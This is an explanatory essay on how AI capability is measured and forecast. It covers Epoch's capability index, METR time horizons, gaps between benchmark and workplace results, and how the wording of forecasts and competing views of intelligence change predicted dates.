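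Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A later model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one. This places it 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. If a new model then scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, it is 1 unit above that benchmark and 4 units above the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch fits all the capabilities and difficulties at once, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

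In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The best scores had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. By mid-August, Epoch's trend line had reached 164.5, and no model had beaten Fable 5's score from June. That shortfall was still within the range Epoch expected. The trend line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 166 to 176.

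A regular trend can also break. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only about 6 points a year. Extending their trend to June 2026 would have given a top score of about 144. That is roughly 19 points too low, an error almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The faster growth may not apply to everything AI does. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models on the results. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests a change in the tests could also explain some of the apparent acceleration. Benchmarks released since 2024 focus more on the kinds of reasoning these models are good at, and separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis admits the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive.

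Epoch AI converts ECI scores into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but an ECI score does not show whether a model could run a company or take over a government. People are also hard to place on the scale, so no value marks the human level.

### The same trend on two scales

Lewis argues that the ECI and time horizons show essentially the same progress, even though on a graph the ECI rises in a straight line while time horizons curve steeply upward. The logarithm of a model's time horizon is closely related both to its ECI score and to the share of METR's tasks that it completes. Each extra 6 percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

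Lewis thinks this pattern has more to do with people than with AI, because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He also shows that hours are a poor unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time, the step from 4.5 to 4.6 would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI before it.

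The choice of scale matters when a forecaster extends a trend. Suppose a model's horizon grows from four to eight hours in four months. It will reach 128 hours in another 16 months if it keeps doubling at that rate, but in ten years if it keeps gaining four hours every four months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, which is a good reason to expect doublings but doesn't guarantee them.

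Lewis's main complaint is that capability has no true unit. This is less of a problem for someone forecasting a date, who needs only a scale on which progress has been regular and a point on it that corresponds to the event. Finding that point is harder because it requires evidence from outside the tests.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has written down. METR therefore compares the time people take on its tasks to the time a new employee or a freelancer would take. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than they do on automatic tests.

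METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are also improving at such tasks. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and it now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

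*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates models' 80 percent time horizons on METR's scale from their ECI scores. For the same models, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap of this size might only delay a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons in ordinary work doubled every four months, they would reach today's test results in about 20 months. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than forecasters expected between June and October, and slower growth would keep lengthening the delay.

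His comparison has weaknesses. One of his estimates, 26.7 hours for the best models in September, is well beyond the range in which METR considers its original tasks reliable. Some of the work employees give AI may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and a few months is a short time to judge a trend. Even so, his data concern actual work, which forecasts about automation need to predict.

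### How the definition changes the date

A small change of wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding year for every occupation, rather than every task, was 2116.

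Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. New evidence can't explain the difference, because both dates come from the same survey. Perhaps people who were asked about whole jobs, such as nursing, thought of difficulties that they overlooked when they were asked about tasks.

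The survey predates reasoning models and the recent mathematical proofs, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Newer forecasts tend to give much earlier dates, but they concern different events. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, by "naive extrapolation", full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI, may be less than a year away. He bases this partly on METR's finding that the speed of Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled since October 2025.

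| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | A model has a 24-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks | End of 2026 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | AGI | About 2029 |
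| Epoch AI | September 2026 | A model scores about 170 on the ECI | January 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | Possibly before the end of 2027 |

These forecasts may be compatible. AI could take over AI research, which happens largely on computers, long before anyone builds a robot that can do a plumber's job better and more cheaply. Someone who quotes only the dates might mistake forecasts about different events for a disagreement about the speed of progress.

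The same problem arises when forecasters agree to use time horizons. As Lewis notes, METR and others often treat a horizon of one month as an important threshold, while the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has extended the trend in 80 percent horizons to values between about 3 and 125 years. Going from one month to three years takes about 5.2 doublings, and reaching 125 years takes about 10.6.

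| Time from a one-month horizon to | If horizons double every 4 months | If horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 125 years | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |

As long as growth stays exponential, even a very large difference in the threshold moves the forecast date by only a few years. If growth slowed, the choice of threshold would matter much more.

### One scale or many

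All these forecasts assume that progress on some tests indicates progress elsewhere. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard (2026) trace disagreements about this assumption to two views of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that can be measured in any system, while pluralists think it is many abilities that depend on context and can't be summarized in a single number.

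Realists and pluralists can therefore interpret the same results differently. If a model's scores rise on forty benchmarks, a realist will conclude that it has become more intelligent, while a pluralist may point out that developers trained it for many of those tests. If the model then fails an easy task, the realist will see a gap that further progress should close, and the pluralist will see evidence that the scores measured something narrower. Studies of how many factors underlie models' scores have not settled this dispute, partly because, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out, the models keep changing.

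Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a pluralist position in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that reducing it to a single quantity requires arbitrary choices. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. So we cannot infer that a system lacks general intelligence because it makes a foolish mistake, or that it can do other kinds of task because it does one brilliantly.

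Events in late 2026 fit this description. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In the same month, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The test found that 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, including one in three of the answers from Anthropic's Claude. Realists would have been wrong to expect systems that can solve famous mathematical problems to also give reliable answers about voting.

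But the comparison does not show that chatbots are less intelligent than people at answering questions about voting. Election rules change, and even an excellent reasoner will give outdated answers without current information. Anthropic also said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a developer interface, though the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. It solved a famous mathematical problem but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, although its low score was partly due to the test's setup.

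A realist can also reply that uneven abilities are compatible with a strong common trend. Lewis thinks people's abilities roughly follow one scale and language models' abilities follow another, only loosely related to the first. AI looks uneven to people because they compare it with themselves. He suggests that a bat scientist might likewise find humans uneven, crediting them with "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

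METR's follow-up research found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons differed widely between fields. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Suppose people score 5 in both mathematics and practical judgment. An AI system scores 8 in mathematics and gains 3 points a year, and it scores 2 in judgment and gains 1 point a year. A single index will track its progress well because the two scores rise together, and its average already matches the human average of 5. But it will take three more years to match people in judgment. A forecast of when AI will do every job depends on the ability that reaches the human level last, while a forecast of when AI becomes dangerous depends on the abilities an attack would need, some of which may already be above the human level.
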